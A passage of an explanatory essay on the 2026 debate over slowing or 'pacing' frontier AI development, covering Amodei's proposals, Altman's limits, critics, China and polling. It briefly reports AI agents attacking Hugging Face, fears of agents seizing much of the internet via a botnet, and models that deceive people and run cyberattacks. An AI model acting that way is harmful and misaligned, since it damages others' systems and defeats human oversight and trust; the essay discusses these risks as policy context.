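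"Accelerationist" is used just as loosely. The British theorist Benjamin Noys popularised it around 2010 as a criticism of writers who thought the way out of capitalism was to intensify it. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted it for a left-wing programme in their 2013 *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. Some white supremacists use the same word for violence meant to hasten social collapse, and the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used it in his manifesto. Verdon's movement is unrelated to that violence, and a critic who uses the shared name to link them is being as misleading as someone who calls every regulator a decel. Turner, in *Into What Anthropology?*, a polemical newsletter, classes Bostrom, Yudkowsky and most AI safety researchers as left accelerationists, on the grounds that they want global institutions to steer AI.

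### From the staff letter to Amodei's essay

The employees' open letter of late July 2026 asked the American government to help develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Fist and Khan, the letter claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that being able to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks. You can accept the first two claims and still doubt the third, for instance if you expect governments to slow the wrong things. On the day OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

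Some supporters were not thinking mainly about extinction. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by someone who missed the letter while on holiday, predicts enormous technological progress in a very short time. The writer fears that an already fragile society will not adapt, and wants to "pull back on the throttle a bit". A person can hold this view without caring about the far future.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He feels the harm of delay personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he now believed that developers must improve their models more slowly. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, he wrote, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of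 agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous models. He compares research on the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

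He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where antitrust law stands in the way.
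3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and would take seriously the difficulty of checking that everybody complied.

According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the companies would use the time to improve their security and monitoring, align their models more reliably, learn what happens inside them, and design harder tests. Amodei prefers checkpoints to a fixed pause. Once a model reached a certain capability level, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before going further.

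The third step is the hardest. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column, compares Amodei's idea of a speed limit with the arms treaties he cites as a model. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a better AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Outside evaluators could tell the difference if China let them in, but that is a lot to ask. Measurement is difficult even in America. The researcher Nathan Lambert told ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still thought "pacing" a better idea than "pause".

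### Who agreed, and who refused

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to a New Indian Express columnist. This was a considerable change for Altman, who joked online in 2023 that Verdon could not out-accelerate him. But El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA* noted that two days after the endorsements, Musk announced a series of new models and Altman promised a large launch that week. The column doesn't conclude that they were lying, since no company wants to be the first to slow down.

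President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He had also said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The more a government believes this, the less reason it has to agree to a slowdown, unless it also believes that losing control of AI would be worse than coming second. Trump did not reject all oversight. On 29 September he signed the White House accord with the technology companies, and Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his own first one.

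*Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial published on 14 September by the conservative website Washington Free Beacon, tells Amodei and his colleagues to "shut up and code". It calls him an effective altruist, evidently as an insult, and repeats Sacks's advice that companies worried about progress should simply stop. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the advice responds to a proposal he did not make. Its better argument is that global pacing would give away America's lead over China. It recounts that in 1945 Robert Oppenheimer told President Truman he had blood on his hands and wanted international control of atomic energy, and that Truman later called him a "crybaby scientist".

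That story supports the editors less than they suppose. In 1946 Truman's own government proposed international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb three years later. So a government can distrust the scientists and still try for an agreement, though the attempt may fail.

China has agreed to talk but, as far as is publicly known, not to slow down. In late September the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) applauded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The channel could help contain an accident, but it commits neither country to a slower pace. ChinaTalk's panel described the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as "turning the crank", meaning that both were still steadily producing models.

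Amodei's critics were not all accelerationists. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but denies that the industry can restrain itself. He points out that bank supervisors matter because they can call on serious government penalties, which METR cannot. He also notes that Amodei's concerns did not lead him to delay selling Anthropic's shares. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

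By mid-September the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson were both warning about AI. The journalist Jasmine Sun told ChinaTalk that much of the left had previously seen the danger as a marketing trick and distrusted safety researchers as members of the same Silicon Valley tribe. She thought public anger about data centres had combined with the news about Hugging Face.

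### An accelerationist reason to slow down

On 22 September the writer Venkatesh Rao published an accelerationist case for pacing AI under the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He adapted it from a military training saying, which means that people who hurry lose more time to mistakes than they save.

Suppose an AI company working at full speed has one serious accident a year and has to stop for three months to repair the damage. It makes nine months of full-speed progress a year. A rival that works at 80% of full speed and has no accidents makes 9.6 months of progress. An accelerationist should prefer the rival, and the argument is stronger if a bad enough accident would lead a frightened government to ban AI for decades.

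But this reasoning supports caution only when it saves at least as much time as it takes. If avoiding accidents meant working at 50% speed, the careful company would make only six months' progress a year, and an accelerationist would accept the accidents. A longtermist might still choose 50%, because some accidents could kill everyone. The two could therefore support the same modest rule in 2026 and disagree about a stricter one later.

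### What had changed by December

On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress turn his ideas into law. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes it, the law would apply only to the leading developers. They would have to submit to tests, admit embedded evaluators, and assess a model's risks both when they start training it and when they release it. Regulators could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency thought it necessary, before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Safety research would be exempt.

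These terms address some of the complaints about regulatory capture, since small companies would be exempt and the leading ones would remain liable for any harm their products did. They don't address the objection of Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). This is Belrose's fear of tyranny on a smaller scale, because an agency that can block one company's model on vague grounds can also favour another's.

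Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and promised not to use any new frontier model for capability research until 14 days after training it. UA.News reports that smaller experiments continued, so the delay will set it back less than six weeks.

Häggström (who had likened AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon) was scornful. He had described Amodei's September proposal as slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe course was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised the 50 to 85. If self-improving AI needed six more generations to become as powerful as he fears, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the delays would come to

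Anthropic's own wait: 6 × 14 days = 84 days

Amodei's proposed law: 6 × 60 to 90 days = 360 to 540 days

The proposed law might therefore provide something like the year or two that Amodei wanted in September, while Anthropic's promise might provide far less. Both estimates are upper limits, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that society limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and raise the limit as safety methods improve. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," Altman wrote, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Brockman would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity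 of ten is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that this plan relies on agreement among the companies and does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Amodei wants the law to decide instead, because a single company that ignored a voluntary agreement could endanger everybody.

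People who want a pause think neither plan is enough. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei has to believe that careful work can make the risks small, since otherwise nothing would justify Anthropic's taking part in the race. Lifland thinks making them small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies disclose how they use their computing capacity and use no more than 15% of it to make models more capable, compared with 64% for the company in their example. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year, and they would use that time to negotiate something stronger.

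American companies may have more room to slow down than the Free Beacon's editors think. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published on 3 December, estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not copy and learn from American models. It concludes that limits on American computing power would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. The estimate depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying and learning from American models, which outsiders can only guess.

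### What do the polls show?

In polls, Americans favour caution on AI by large margins. In April 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on some AI development, YouGov found 58 to 61% of American adults in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, used wording it considered more neutral and found 51% in favour and 25% against. In July 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. Rodriguez reports that by 2026 two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, thought AI was moving too fast.

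People who say they want AI slowed may be thinking of their jobs, their children's homework or a nearby data centre. Amodei's waiting period would do little about any of these concerns, and a ban on data centres would barely affect a company that already has enough computers. Their answers are also not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, since most respondents know no more about that than anyone else.

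Few polls mention what people might give up if AI slowed down. Gallup came closer in the spring of 2025, when it asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Eighty percent said yes, while 9% wanted to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. But someone worried only about hackers stealing her bank details could easily have chosen the first answer, and Gallup did not ask whether she would accept a later cure for cancer in exchange for those rules.
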